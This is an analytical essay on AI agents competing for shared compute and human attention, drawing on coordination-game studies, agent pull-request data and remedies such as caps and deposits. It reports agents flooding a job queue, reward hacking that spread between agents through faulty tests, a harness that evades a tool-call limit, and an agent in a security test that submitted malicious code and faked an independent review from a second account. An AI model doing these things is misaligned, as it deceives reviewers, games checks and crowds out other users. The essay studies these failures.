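In the experiment with the most extreme result, Anthropic asked agents to manage job queues for a system with limited bandwidth. When the agents had no other way to coordinate, they soon set up background programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million job requests and accepted 117, or about one in 20,000. This experiment also has the fewest published details.

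Anthropic attributes the flood of requests to agents making similar decisions, but doesn't report which model they ran on, how many there were, what they stood to gain or how often the flood occurred. Without those details, it is hard to tell whether the agents were trying to get ahead of each other or only failed to coordinate. If each free slot went to whichever request arrived next, an agent would have gained by sending requests more often than its rivals, and the others would have had to keep up. A queue that gave every job a numbered ticket would have removed that advantage.

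Despite these gaps, the test is closer to real work than the others in one respect. The agents could do more than choose between going ahead and waiting, and they wrote programs that multiplied their demands.

### Matching the remedy to the failure

| Experiment | What the agents knew | Likely reason for the waste |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | The goal of avoiding cuts, and each round's allocations and cuts | Motive, and perhaps coordination |
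| Willis and colleagues, groups of 64 | The rules, and how many cooperated in the last round | Motive, which depended on users' instructions |
| *Draining the Energy Commons* | The reserve's level and expected inflow | Failure to work out the consequences, and perhaps coordination |
| Ezaki and colleagues, old status report | Capacities as they were two rounds earlier | Knowledge |
| Ezaki and colleagues, last round | Both capacities and, in some tests, the number of rivals | Coordination |
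| Mori and Johnson | Capacity, number of agents and recent attendance | Motive, and perhaps coordination |
| Anthropic's job queue | – | Coordination, and perhaps motive |

Limits and charges are the most dependable remedies for bad motives because they work whatever the agent is trying to achieve. If Huang and colleagues' server had refused requests above 4 teraflops, each agent would have received 4 instead of the 2 it gets when everyone asks for the maximum. A charge could do the same. Suppose a teraflop is worth 1 to each agent and the others all ask for 4. An agent that asks for more than 4 gains at most 0.6 per extra teraflop requested, so any charge between 0.6 and 1 per teraflop would make 4 its best request. Rules made by users would also work if they included penalties. Restraint helps only while principals leave it on, and Willis and colleagues' simulation gives some reason to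 think that many would turn it off.

Missing knowledge is often the easiest problem to fix. A service can publish its capacity and current load, and a few dozen words made a large difference to Ezaki and colleagues' agents. A charge that rises with congestion also conveys this information, if the agent receives the price before it acts. A limit works even if the agents understand nothing, but whoever sets it must know how much use the resource can sustain. In the energy experiment, a limit of 2.5 kilowatt-hours per household would have sustained a reserve that regrew by 10 a round but slowly drained one that regrew by 9.17. People who have relied on a resource for years, like the fishers at Alanya, may know its limits better than a platform's operator does.

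Asking agents to be considerate isn't enough to prevent failures of coordination. If all nine of Ezaki and colleagues' agents had left the larger server to the others, only two jobs would have been completed. A higher price at the larger server might also have kept all nine away, if agents on the same model all reacted to it alike. A cap on jobs per agent would have changed nothing, because each agent had only one. These agents needed a way to decide who went where, such as a rota agreed by the users, a scheduler run by the platform or a random draw.

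Restraint therefore looks useful as a default but too weak to rely on when a resource is scarce. Mori and Johnson's study shows that a developer can get a lot of restraint with little effort through prompts. The energy experiment shows that agents can fail quickly once their needs exceed the supply, even when a small sacrifice would be enough.

### From taking a share to launching copies

Some of this evidence will soon be out of date. Most of the models in the energy experiment and all of those in Willis and colleagues' study were small and cheap, and ran mainly with little reasoning. Several of the models Mori and Johnson tested were already old at the time. Better models might plan further ahead, but they don't necessarily coordinate better, since Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol crowded onto one server just as Haiku did.

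The games are also artificial. Real agents can often wait, ask their users what to do, or move the work to another service. They may also face strangers whose needs they know nothing about. *ClashBench* (2026) uses more realistic conflicts, in which something else already occupies what the agent needs, such as memory on a graphics chip, slots for simultaneous requests or room for another process. But handling such a conflict is different from deciding how much new demand to create.

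In all the experiments above, the researchers fixed the number of agents in advance, so none tested how many copies an agent would choose to launch while other people were using the same resource. Designs for systems that make this decision mostly cover its effects on whoever launches the copies. *AgentSpawn* (2026) weighs the cost and delay of a new subagent against the time it saves, and suggests that launching one is worthwhile when the subtask would take a single agent more than 15 minutes. In *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026), the parent agent writes a script that launches as many subagents as the workload requires, with no fixed cap. The script also gets around the AI service's limit on how many tools an agent can call in one turn.

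Researchers could test this directly without much difficulty by giving an agent a job that splits into fifty parts, letting it choose how many subagents to start, and varying only how busy the service already is with other people's work. Suppose that in the earlier example, with N copies on one service, other owners are already running 30 copies. An agent that follows the launch rule would add 10, while one that considers only its own principal would add 25.

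## Whether it matters that the agents are copies

An agent deciding how many subagents to launch may be one of thousands running on the same model, all making that decision for different people. Choosing alike can help these agents when everyone gains if everyone holds back. But if a resource can serve only some of those who ask, agents that choose alike will all ask at once or all stay away.

### Twins in a prisoner's dilemma

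Suppose two agents run on the same model, work for different owners, and share a service. Each can hold back or launch more copies, with the same payoffs as in the mediator game described earlier. In each cell, the first number is the row agent's payoff and the second is the other agent's.

| | Other holds back | Other launches more |
|---|---|---|
| Holds back | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Launches more | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

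This is a prisoner's dilemma. An agent gains 1 by launching more, whatever the other does, but if both do it they get 1 each instead of 2. The twin argument is that two agents who reason identically will make the same choice, so either both get 2 or both get 1. An agent that knows this should hold back, even if it cares only about its own owner. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called this reasoning superrationality. It resembles asking "What if everyone did this?", except that an agent can expect its copies to do what it does.

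Holding back can be the better choice even if the twins don't always choose alike. If the other agent makes the same choice with probability q and the opposite choice otherwise, holding back yields 2q on average and launching more yields q + 3(1 − q) = 3 − 2q. Holding back is then better if q is above 3/4.

Philosophers disagree about this argument because neither agent's choice causes the other's. According to causal decision theory, an agent should count only the effects of its own choice, and launching more gains it 1 whatever its twin does. Evidential decision theory lets the agent treat its own choice as evidence of what its twin will do. The dispute used to have little practical importance, since people don't have exact twins.

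In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine models how similar the other player was to them. When similarity wasn't mentioned, every model except the oldest, GPT-4o, defected essentially every time. As the similarity score rose from 0 to 100 percent, six models went from never cooperating to always cooperating, switching by a score of 60 to 80 percent. GPT 5.4 mini always defected. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70 percent of the time at a score of 80 percent, but not at all at higher scores.

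The models' written reasoning was mostly about their own payoffs, so this kind of cooperation doesn't depend on altruism. But it may be easy to exploit, because Gemini and Claude responded even to scores that were random noise. A selfish owner might get them to cooperate by falsely claiming that its agent was their twin.

Cooperation also became much harder with more than two players. Kundu and colleagues prove a limit on how badly agents who reason this way can do. Let b be the probability that another agent would change its plan along with this one, and R the gap between the highest and lowest payoffs. If n agents all follow the same plan and none wants to change it, each falls short of the best common plan by at most

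R(1 − bⁿ⁻¹).

With b = 0.95, that is 5 percent of R for two agents, 37 percent for ten and over 99 percent for a hundred, where the guarantee is almost worthless.

The twin argument is also least useful where copies are most alike. Copies in one agent tree serve the same principal, so they have little conflict of interest to overcome. Copies in different trees have different instructions and have read different things, so they are less certain to choose alike. Agents that do choose alike can also choose badly. In an Anthropic experiment, agents that could talk to each other while playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma settled on the same strategy and all defected at the same time, which lowered their total rewards.

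### The El Farol bar

*Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality* (Arthur, 1994) presents the El Farol problem, in which 100 people enjoy a bar only if fewer than 60 of them go. Any forecast they all share proves wrong, because it leads either all of them or none of them to go. When Arthur simulated people who used a variety of forecasting rules, attendance averaged about 60.

The smallest version has two agents and a service that can handle one request at a time. An agent gains 1 if only it sends a request. If both send requests, the service fails and each agent loses 1 in wasted work.

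| | Other waits | Other sends a request |
|---|---|---|
| Waits | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Sends a request | 1, 0 | −1, −1 |

The outcomes here are good only when the agents choose differently. If copies always make the same choice, the best they can do is wait forever.

They can do better by sharing a rule that includes chance. If each sends a request with probability p, each gets p(1 − p) − p² = p − 2p² on average. This is highest at p = 1/4, where each gets 1/8. Selfish agents who treat each other's choices as independent would settle on p = 1/2 and average zero. So the twin argument helps even here, as long as the copies share only the rule and make their random draws separately. Taking turns would be better still, giving each an average of 1/2.

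In a larger group, even a slight tendency to choose alike matters. Mori and Johnson show that if N agents each go ahead with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between any two agents' choices, the variance of total demand is

Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ].

In the earlier example, 100 agents shared 50 places and each went ahead with probability 0.4. The table shows how correlation affects them, assuming that their shared probability of going ahead varies from round to round according to a beta distribution.

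| Correlation between two agents | Standard deviation of demand | Rounds with overload |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9 | 2% |
| 0.01 | 6.9 | 7% |
| 0.1 | 16.2 | 26% |

A correlation of 0.01 would be almost impossible to notice in two agents, but a hundred agents form 4,950 pairs.

However, agents can overload a resource without making correlated choices. In Mori and Johnson's study, the three optimistic agents made nearly uncorrelated choices, but they overloaded a single place in 89 percent of rounds because each went ahead most of the time.

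### How alike copies are

When Anthropic started 30 agents on the same model at once to build a game, 18 created a Git branch (a separate line of work) called "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". Anthropic expects agents that make similar decisions about resources to cause sudden scarcity, as in the example of the flooded job queue. It also expects more variety outside the lab, where agents have different backgrounds and run on different companies' models.

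These examples don't show whether copies can differ when they would benefit from it. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models and 301 people to name things such as a city or a colour. Some had a reason to match another player's answer, some had a reason to differ, and some had neither. The table shows how often two players gave the same answer.

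| | People | Copies of one model | Different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reason to match or differ | 14% | 58% | 36% |
| Matching pays | 31% | 72% | 52% |
| Differing pays | 4% | 27% | 8% |

Copies adjusted to the incentive, but far too little when they needed to differ. In their reasoning, they often mentioned choosing something obscure, but they probably thought of the same obscure answers. Telling them they faced a copy of themselves had little effect.

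All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones can do better in pairs. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told 13 models that the other players ran on the same model. Scores ran from −1 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best, with 0 for what independent, self-interested players would achieve. In games that reward different choices, several small models scored below −0.5, but GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86. It scored no more than 0.60 in the prisoner's dilemma, so copies don't always struggle more when they need to choose differently. The two strongest models weren't tested in larger groups, where Ezaki and colleagues saw nine copies crowd onto one server.

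Larger groups of copies did do badly in a minority game, a version of El Farol in which agents choose between two sides and those on the less crowded side win. Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026), in *Crowded at the Frontier*, mixed Gemini 3.1 Pro agents with weaker Flash-Lite ones in groups of 11. Winners gained 1 point a round and losers lost 1. A single Pro agent averaged 0.11 points a round more than the Flash-Lite agents, but two or three had no advantage, and when there were six, they each averaged 0.33 points less. In all-Pro groups, agents lost an average of 0.40 points a round, compared with about 0.25 if they had all chosen by coin flip.

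Chong and colleagues ran each mixture only one to three times, so these figures are rough. But the correlation between two Pro agents in mixed groups was 0.22 to 0.25, more than twice the highest value in the table of overloads above. So an owner who pays for the best model may gain less from it as other people's agents switch to it too.

Using different companies' models may not make agents independent either. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and compared the parts of their decisions that the gap between price and true value didn't explain. More capable pairs of models were more alike, and it made no significant difference whether both came from the same company. If each agent's unexplained part has variance σ² and any two have correlation ρ, the variance of the average over N agents is

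(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

Adding agents shrinks the first term towards zero but leaves the second unchanged. In this experiment, the second term was about half the variance of a single model. Ballestero and colleagues found a larger benefit from mixing models, but their task was naming a city, which allows more varied answers than deciding whether to buy or sell.

In the simulated market, similarity among the traders helped when they had good information. Prices followed true value more closely as language models replaced traders who acted at random. But when every model read the same misleading commentary, pricing errors grew to five to seven times the baseline. Likewise, copies of an agent can all back off in time if they all receive a correct warning of congestion, but they will all be misled if the status report they read is outdated.

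### A study in which diversity seemed to do harm

*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* appears to contradict the case for variety. It found that using diverse models raised overload when places were scarce and lowered it when places were plentiful.

Seven agents competed for between one and six places. Each agent's model saw how many had gone ahead in recent rounds and predicted the next number. From that prediction, a program calculated f, the chance that there would be room. The agent then went ahead with probability

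df + (1 − d)(1 − f),

where d is its disposition. An agent with d = 1 follows the forecast, and one with d = 0 does the opposite.

The study compared groups of identical agents with diverse groups, but it did not measure how diverse each group was. The diverse groups used six small models from three families. In the more advanced versions, the agents' dispositions also started evenly spread from 0 to 1 and changed with experience, and in one version agents formed groups with others of similar disposition. When the resource had few places, identical agents overloaded it least. Once there were places for more than about half the agents, the advanced diverse groups overloaded it less than the identical agents did, and soon had almost no overload.

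The study attributes this to the size of the groups that act together, because the variance of demand grows with the sum of the squared group sizes. For seven agents acting as one group, that sum is 7² = 49. For groups of three, three and one, it is 3² + 3² + 1² = 19. A group of three fits when there are four places but causes an overload when there are only two.

By the same measure, seven independent agents give only 7 × 1² = 7. The study's identical agents were independent in this way, because each one was a separate coin flip with probability C/N. The comparison is therefore between the C/N rule and language models, and it doesn't test copies that think alike. A second set of identical agents, which learned from their results and could all herd together, did worst when places were scarce, which fits Anthropic's observations.

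The reversal may also have a simpler cause than groups. The evenly spread dispositions average 1/2. If all the models make the same forecast, the average probability of going ahead is then f/2 + (1 − f)/2 = 1/2, whatever the forecast. About 3.5 agents would go ahead on average, however many places there were. Seven fair coins behave in much the same way:

| Places | Overload under the C/N rule | Overload with seven fair coins |
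|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 94% |
| 2 | 32% | 77% |
| 3 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 36% | 23% |
| 5 | 36% | 6% |
| 6 | 34% | 1% |

Fair coins become the better choice between three and four places, about where the study's results also reverse. With one place, the agents that formed groups overloaded it in 91.5 percent of rounds, close to the 94 percent for coins. When places were plentiful, only three or four of these agents went ahead on average, so they avoided overload partly by leaving places empty. The study is therefore weak evidence against using different models, and better evidence of the risk from agents whose demand doesn't adjust to capacity.

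### How habits spread

Agents can also become alike by copying each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received instructions not to cheat and a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. Only 7 percent of agents working alone cheated, but 94 percent did after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat, 34 percent of the agents who saw a cheat went on to cheat themselves.

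In networks of 256 agents, each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. Warnings from honest agents kept cheating to 12 percent after three rounds, compared with 30 percent without warnings.

Cheating did not always spread. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat, although Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Opus model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. Within one conversation, 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32 percent of those that hadn't. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39 and 32 percent. A new subagent with its own context may therefore pick up little of its parent's tendency to cheat.

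This is only indirect evidence about resource use, since every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. The cheat gave agents a passing program they didn't have, whereas agents can already send more requests. Cheating also took nothing from the other agents, while heavy use of a shared resource leaves less for them. That could make agents hold back, or hurry to take their share first.

Strangers on a public service also can't usually see each other's requests. Ostrom's principles would suggest a usage log open to all, which would help users catch those who take too much. But others might also learn from the log that taking too much works. Showing penalties in it could discourage them. In one of Vaid's experiments, adding a line that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat cut copying from 96 to 68 percent.

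### Making copies choose differently

Random delays suit copies that would otherwise act at the same moment, and their main drawback is the wait. If a service accepts 20 requests a second, a hundred copies need at least five seconds to spread out, and a thousand need 50. As with the C/N rule, ordinary software should make the random draws. When Chong and colleagues gave agents private random numbers to use as they liked, the stronger model's choices fitted a simple rule based on the number only 58 percent of the time, against 50 percent by chance, and the model didn't regain its advantage.

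Delays don't help copies that would all choose the same thing regardless of when they act. In *Theory of Scene* (2026), identical agents had to divide up targets without talking. They chose the same target, collided, revised their choices in the same way and collided again. More of the same reasoning can't break such a tie. *LoopBench* (2025), which tests agents arranged in a ring, leaves out simple rules without randomness because they provably fail in that arrangement.

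Giving copies different instructions can keep them from all making the same choice, if the instructions concern the decision at hand. Calling one agent "Leader" and another "Follower" didn't help in *Theory of Scene*, because the labels didn't specify which target belonged to whom. But giving copies different personas made their answers match less often in Ballestero and colleagues' experiments, even when matching was rewarded, and so did raising the temperature, a setting that adds randomness to a model's text. Variety that keeps agents from all choosing one server could therefore make it harder for them to agree on a limit. Mixing models can also mean using weaker ones, and changes to a program conflicted about twice as often when they came from different kinds of coding agents.

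Assigned turns waste the least capacity when every agent always has work to do. Within a tree, the parent can easily arrange them by numbering its copies and giving each its own time or part of the job. Separate trees have no common parent, so the service or its users must keep a list of who is taking part, and an owner with false accounts gets extra turns. Fixed turns also go unused when their holders have no work. If each owner has work only 30 percent of the time, seven turns in ten are wasted on average, unless a scheduler checks who has work before each turn.

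## What many agents do to human attention

Random delays and assigned turns work when a service could handle every request with a little more time. They don't help a person who can check six results an hour while agents deliver 24, because the backlog grows however evenly the results arrive. A company that runs short of servers can rent more the same day, but a person may need months of practice to judge changes to a particular program. Unpaid volunteers also do much of this work.

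The burden falls on principals, who have to check what their agents produce, and on strangers who receive the output, such as maintainers of open-source software.

### One person checking many agents

Amdahl's law, which Gunther's formula extends, also applies to people. If a fraction s of the work has to pass through one person and n agents share the rest, the work gets done faster by a factor of

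1 / (s + (1 − s)/n).

Suppose each job takes an agent 50 minutes and the person then needs 10 minutes to check it, so s is 1/6. These are the times for sixty jobs:

| Agents | Agents' work | Checking | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 hours | 10 hours | 60 hours | 1 |
| 5 | 10 hours | 10 hours | 20 hours | 3 |
| 20 | 2.5 hours | 10 hours | 12.5 hours | 4.8 |
| 60 | 50 minutes | 10 hours | 10.8 hours | 5.5 |

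The speed-up can never exceed 6, because checking alone takes ten hours. The formula assumes that checking starts only when the agents have finished. A person who checks while the agents work needs even fewer agents, since five finish six jobs an hour, which is as many as the person can check. Twenty agents finish 24 jobs an hour, so 18 unchecked results pile up every hour. After an eight-hour day, 144 results are waiting, which would take 24 hours to check.

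In *The Orchestration Tax is You*, Osmani (2026) makes this argument about programmers and concludes that most can properly review the work of only a few agents at a time. Programmers can raise that limit by checking work more quickly, but not by using faster agents. Osmani suggests having agents use tests or screenshots to prove that the routine parts of their work are correct, so that people judge only the remaining fifth. If that cut checking from ten minutes per job to two, the person could check 30 jobs an hour.

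People can also speed up checking by not reading carefully. Osmani warns that reviewers who try to keep up through effort alone end up accepting code because they have no attention left to form an opinion about it. A principal's limited attention therefore does less to limit how many agents are launched than Amdahl's law implies.

### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company did not limit spending on AI tools. By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The paper attributes a gain of about 50 percent to developers' own use of AI but can't determine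 what caused the rest.

The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load doubled. The typical pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An AI review | 19% | 84% |

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled. Together with the growth in volume, these figures imply that about nine times as many pull requests received no human review.

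This did no obvious damage. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and AI-written changes weren't followed by unusually many bug fixes. He and his colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but such measures miss faults that nobody has noticed yet and what developers no longer learn about the code when they stop reading it. The target may have made matters worse, because it counted merged pull requests and ignored reviewers' time. It gave developers credit for opening more pull requests, even though this left their colleagues with more to read.

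*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code projects from 224 organisations that work on AI. People other than the author reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests with no sign of AI, but fewer than 30 percent of those from people who run fleets of agents. The review rate for this second group was already only about 50 percent in early 2024, so agents probably explain only part of the gap.

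### More code, few more releases

Skipping reviews doesn't remove every human bottleneck, because someone still has to turn code into a product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and matched those who took up AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. They estimate the combined effect of tools that complete lines of code, agents that work alongside a programmer and agents that work alone:

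| Measure | Increase |
|---|---|
| Commits | 180% |
| Pull requests | about 150% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Releases | 30% |

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by how poorly code substitutes for human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where 0 would mean that code can't replace any human effort. If X is the amount of code, H is human effort, and the two matter equally, output at one stage of production is then

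Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3).

Starting from X = H = 1, doubling the code raises output by 21 percent. Ten times as much code raises it by 26 percent, and adding more code beyond that has almost no effect.

The bottleneck may not be the whole explanation, because developers with agents may also write more small programs that they never meant to release. But users' attention appears to be limited too. More new apps have reached the four app marketplaces in the study since mid-2025, yet total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't grown. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the extra apps are poor or people haven't found them.

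### Requests to strangers

*What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (Treude and Baltes, 2026) reports that agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month on GitHub by June 2026. GitHub's chief operating officer, Kyle Daigle, gave the same figure for March on the podcast AI & I, so the actual number in June was probably higher.

Most of these agent pull requests probably needed no attention from strangers. In *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, Russo (2026) studied 33,596 of them from the last week of 2024 through July 2025, all in projects with more than 100 stars (GitHub's equivalent of likes). Of those that were merged, 58 percent were merged within six minutes. Only 40 percent of all the requests drew a review or comment from another account, presumably because many of the agents were working on their owners' own projects. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market*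 (2026) similarly found a human reviewer for only 44 percent of 268 merged agent pull requests from the summer of 2026.

In *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026) searched 10,000 popular, established GitHub projects for pull requests that maintainers had marked with words such as "slop", meaning low-value AI output. After they removed false matches, 1,786 pull requests remained, the first from July 2024. The monthly number rose from 62 in January 2026 to a peak of 342 in May and was still 335 in July. Maintainers merged only 11 of the 1,786.

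Only 76 of the 10,000 projects had any, and two projects received 42 percent of the total. The count is a minimum, because many maintainers close such requests without using those words. The count also depends on the maintainers' judgement, and some of the requests may have come from inexperienced people who didn't use AI. The study therefore shows a heavy burden on a few projects, but can't show how common the problem is elsewhere.

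Half of the requests closed without merging were closed within about six and a half hours. Maintainers gave no reason in 439 cases, which Raskin and colleagues suspect was partly due to fatigue. When maintainers did give a reason, the most common were that contributors had broken the project's rules on AI, that the changes made no sense, or that the code looked AI-generated.

Ghostty is a program for typing commands to a computer. Its maintainers explained their restrictions by writing that agents had "eliminated the natural effort-based backpressure" on careless contributions. Writing a change used to take hours, which few people would spend on a project they didn't care about. The effort deterred careless contributions, although nobody had designed it to. An agent can now write a change for a few cents, but reading it takes as long as before.

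### Useful work needs readers too

Many agent contributions are good enough to accept. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) found that 489 Python projects had merged 7,293 of 9,428 agent pull requests, or 77 percent, by November 2025. The merged changes introduced bugs about as often as human changes, or less often. *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (AI World, 2026) reports that across a million projects, the share of pull requests co-authored by an agent rose from 2 to 10 percent between October 2025 and May 2026, while the share rejected fell.

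These averages combine very different merge rates. OpenAI's Codex wrote nearly two thirds of the pull requests that Mazloomzadeh and colleagues studied, and projects merged 90 percent of them, compared with about 55 percent of those from the other agents combined. Merge rates also depend on the project and on who decides what to merge. In *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?*, Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe (2026) studied about 349,000 pull requests that change the configuration of servers and networks. Projects merged 87.4 percent of those with undisclosed agent involvement and 78.9 percent of human ones. Within the same project, though, agents' requests were 4 percentage points less likely to be merged. The higher overall rate therefore comes from agents working more often in projects that accept nearly everything, perhaps because the owner launched the agent.

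Even correct work, such as reports of real security flaws, can arrive faster than people can use it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026) describes a critical review by VulnCheck, a security firm. In Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI, VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to maintainers. The ledger may lag behind the repairs, and many of the reports may be recent. Still, maintainers can't discard the backlog as they would a pointless pull request, because attackers with similar models may find the same flaws. If an agent includes a tested repair with its report, maintainers have less to do, though they still have to check the repair.

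### What readers have tried

Each of the four answers has at least one version that protects human attention, and each version shuts out different people.

| Response | Answer it belongs to | Whom it shuts out |
|---|---|---|
| Published rules on the use of AI | Restraint | People who want their agents to contribute unsupervised |
| Caps on open requests or monthly submissions | Hard limits | People with a lot of good work to submit |
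| Vouching by a maintainer | Rules made by users | Newcomers whom no maintainer knows |
| Closing a project to outside code | Rules made by users | Everyone outside the project |
| Refundable deposits | Charges and new capacity | People who can't spare the money |
| AI reviewers | Charges and new capacity | People whose good work the reviewer misjudges |

Vouching and closing fit Ostrom's model only partly, because a project's owners make its rules, and the contributors, who use up the maintainers' attention, usually have no vote.

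Published rules are the mildest response. LLVM, a set of tools for building programming languages, forbids agents to act in its online spaces without human approval. The Rust project accepts code from language models only if the author discloses it and has arranged the change beforehand. Developers could train agents to read such rules before submitting anything. But maintainers cited a breach of their AI rules in 141 of the cases Raskin and colleagues collected, and only 14 percent of authors had disclosed using AI without being asked. The sample contains only requests that maintainers objected to, so it doesn't show how many people read the rules and either obeyed them or decided not to submit anything.

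### Caps on submissions

GitHub (2026) introduced a setting in June that lets maintainers limit how many pull requests an outsider may have open in a project at once. Someone who reaches the limit has to close a request, or get one merged, before opening another. Drafts don't count, and maintainers can exempt people they trust. Since August, organisations have been able to manage the limit centrally for all their projects (GitHub, *Set pull request limits at the organization level*, 2026).

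According to GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*, pull requests opened by a user's agents count towards that user's limit. Launching fifty agents therefore doesn't raise the limit, as with an inherited budget. Contributors also have to decide which of their changes are worth reviewing, so some of the judging moves back to the people who caused the work. Maintainers of Homebrew, a tool for installing software, and AutoGPT, an agent program, told GitHub that the cap had helped.

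The cap does much less when many people each send a few requests. The median author in Raskin and colleagues' sample opened only one of the unwanted requests. One project, Click, received 291 from 256 accounts, so even a limit of one per person ever would have stopped only 35. The cap also applies to each project separately. A principal who opens one request in each of a thousand projects never reaches it, and GitHub says it is still looking for a way to detect this.

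The same weakness may explain what happened at arXiv, where researchers post papers before formal publication and volunteer moderators check them. Monthly submissions roughly doubled in two years, reaching 40,363 in September 2026. The server's announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, limited each submitter to two papers a month from October 1 and called the limit a stopgap. Submissions still rose to 42,152 in October, a record at the time, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (November 2026).

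That is a rise of 4.4 percent in a month, faster than the roughly 3 percent a month that would double submissions in two years. One month is too short to judge the limit, and submissions might have risen further without it. But if most submitters post no more than two papers a month, the limit can't reduce the total much. It can only stop a few people from taking a large share of the moderators' time. It might also restrict someone who submits papers for a large research group but wrote none of them.

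### Vouching and closed doors

Ghostty automatically closes pull requests from anyone a maintainer hasn't vouched for. This applies Ostrom's principle of clear boundaries, and it works against a crowd of strangers where caps don't. It also avoids the problem Douceur raised, that false identities can vouch for each other, because only vouching by a maintainer counts.

False endorsements are already a practical concern. In July, according to Willison (2026), the British government's AI Security Institute gave agents Internet access during a security test. An agent running on Claude Mythos 5 opened a GitHub account and submitted a malicious change to a stranger's project. It then used a second account to pose as an independent reviewer who had found nothing wrong with the code. The attempt failed, but a project that let any two accounts vouch for a third would have been easy to fool.

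Vouching also takes attention, since a maintainer has to learn enough about a newcomer to decide. Some projects have stopped vetting newcomers and refuse outside code instead. The web browser Ladybird accepts code only from its own maintainers. OpenAI accepts no outside code for Codex and explains that writing code is "comparatively straightforward with the help of Codex itself". Maintainers with good agents may need strangers' code less.

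Projects that restrict contributions from strangers may still need some of them as future maintainers. Project owners have traditionally watched what newcomers contribute and promoted the best of them to maintainer. Treude and Baltes warn that restrictions may remove both this record of contributions and the chance to learn from reviews. A project could therefore save its maintainers' time now and have fewer maintainers later. Nobody has measured this yet, but Treude and Baltes plan to compare projects before and after they restrict contributions.

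Jazzband, a group of Python projects, took the opposite approach and gave everyone who joined the right to change its code. Its founder, Jannis Leidel, announced its closure in March 2026 and blamed the flood of AI-generated requests. Leidel wrote that only one in ten of these requests met a project's standards.

A less drastic idea is to accept outsiders' requests but not their code. Alejandro Revilla, who founded the payment software project jPOS, proposed that contributors submit a prompt, which maintainers would refine and run with their own agents. A prompt is usually much shorter than the resulting code. The maintainers would still have to check the result and pay for the computing, although another developer has suggested that supporters could donate tokens. Treude and Baltes found no project that had tried either idea.

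### Deposits for a reader's time

Requiring senders to put down a deposit with each message would restore some of the deterrent that agents have removed. The reader would return the money unless the message was a waste of time. Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash proposed a scheme of this kind for email in 2004, in *An Economic Answer to Unsolicited Communication*.

Suppose a pull request costs 50 cents in tokens, acceptance is worth $40 to the sender, and reading it takes 15 minutes of a maintainer's time, worth $15. If p is the chance of acceptance and D the deposit, sending pays when

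40p − 0.50 − (1 − p)D > 0.

Without a deposit, sending a request is profitable on average whenever its chance of acceptance is above 1.25 percent. A principal who sends 100 requests with a 5 percent chance each makes $150 on average and uses up 25 hours of maintainers' time, worth $1,500. A $15 deposit raises the break-even chance to 28 percent, and the same principal would lose $1,275 on average.

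Unlike a cap, the deposit works equally well against one person with a hundred requests and a hundred people with one. As with any flat fee per request, people can't avoid it by using false accounts. But the maintainer gains by rejecting good work and keeping the money. Giving forfeited deposits to charity would remove that temptation, though readers would then get nothing for their time. A student with a good idea and little confidence might also decide not to risk $15, while a large company would hardly notice the amount. Returning deposits quickly and exempting people with an accepted contribution would help.

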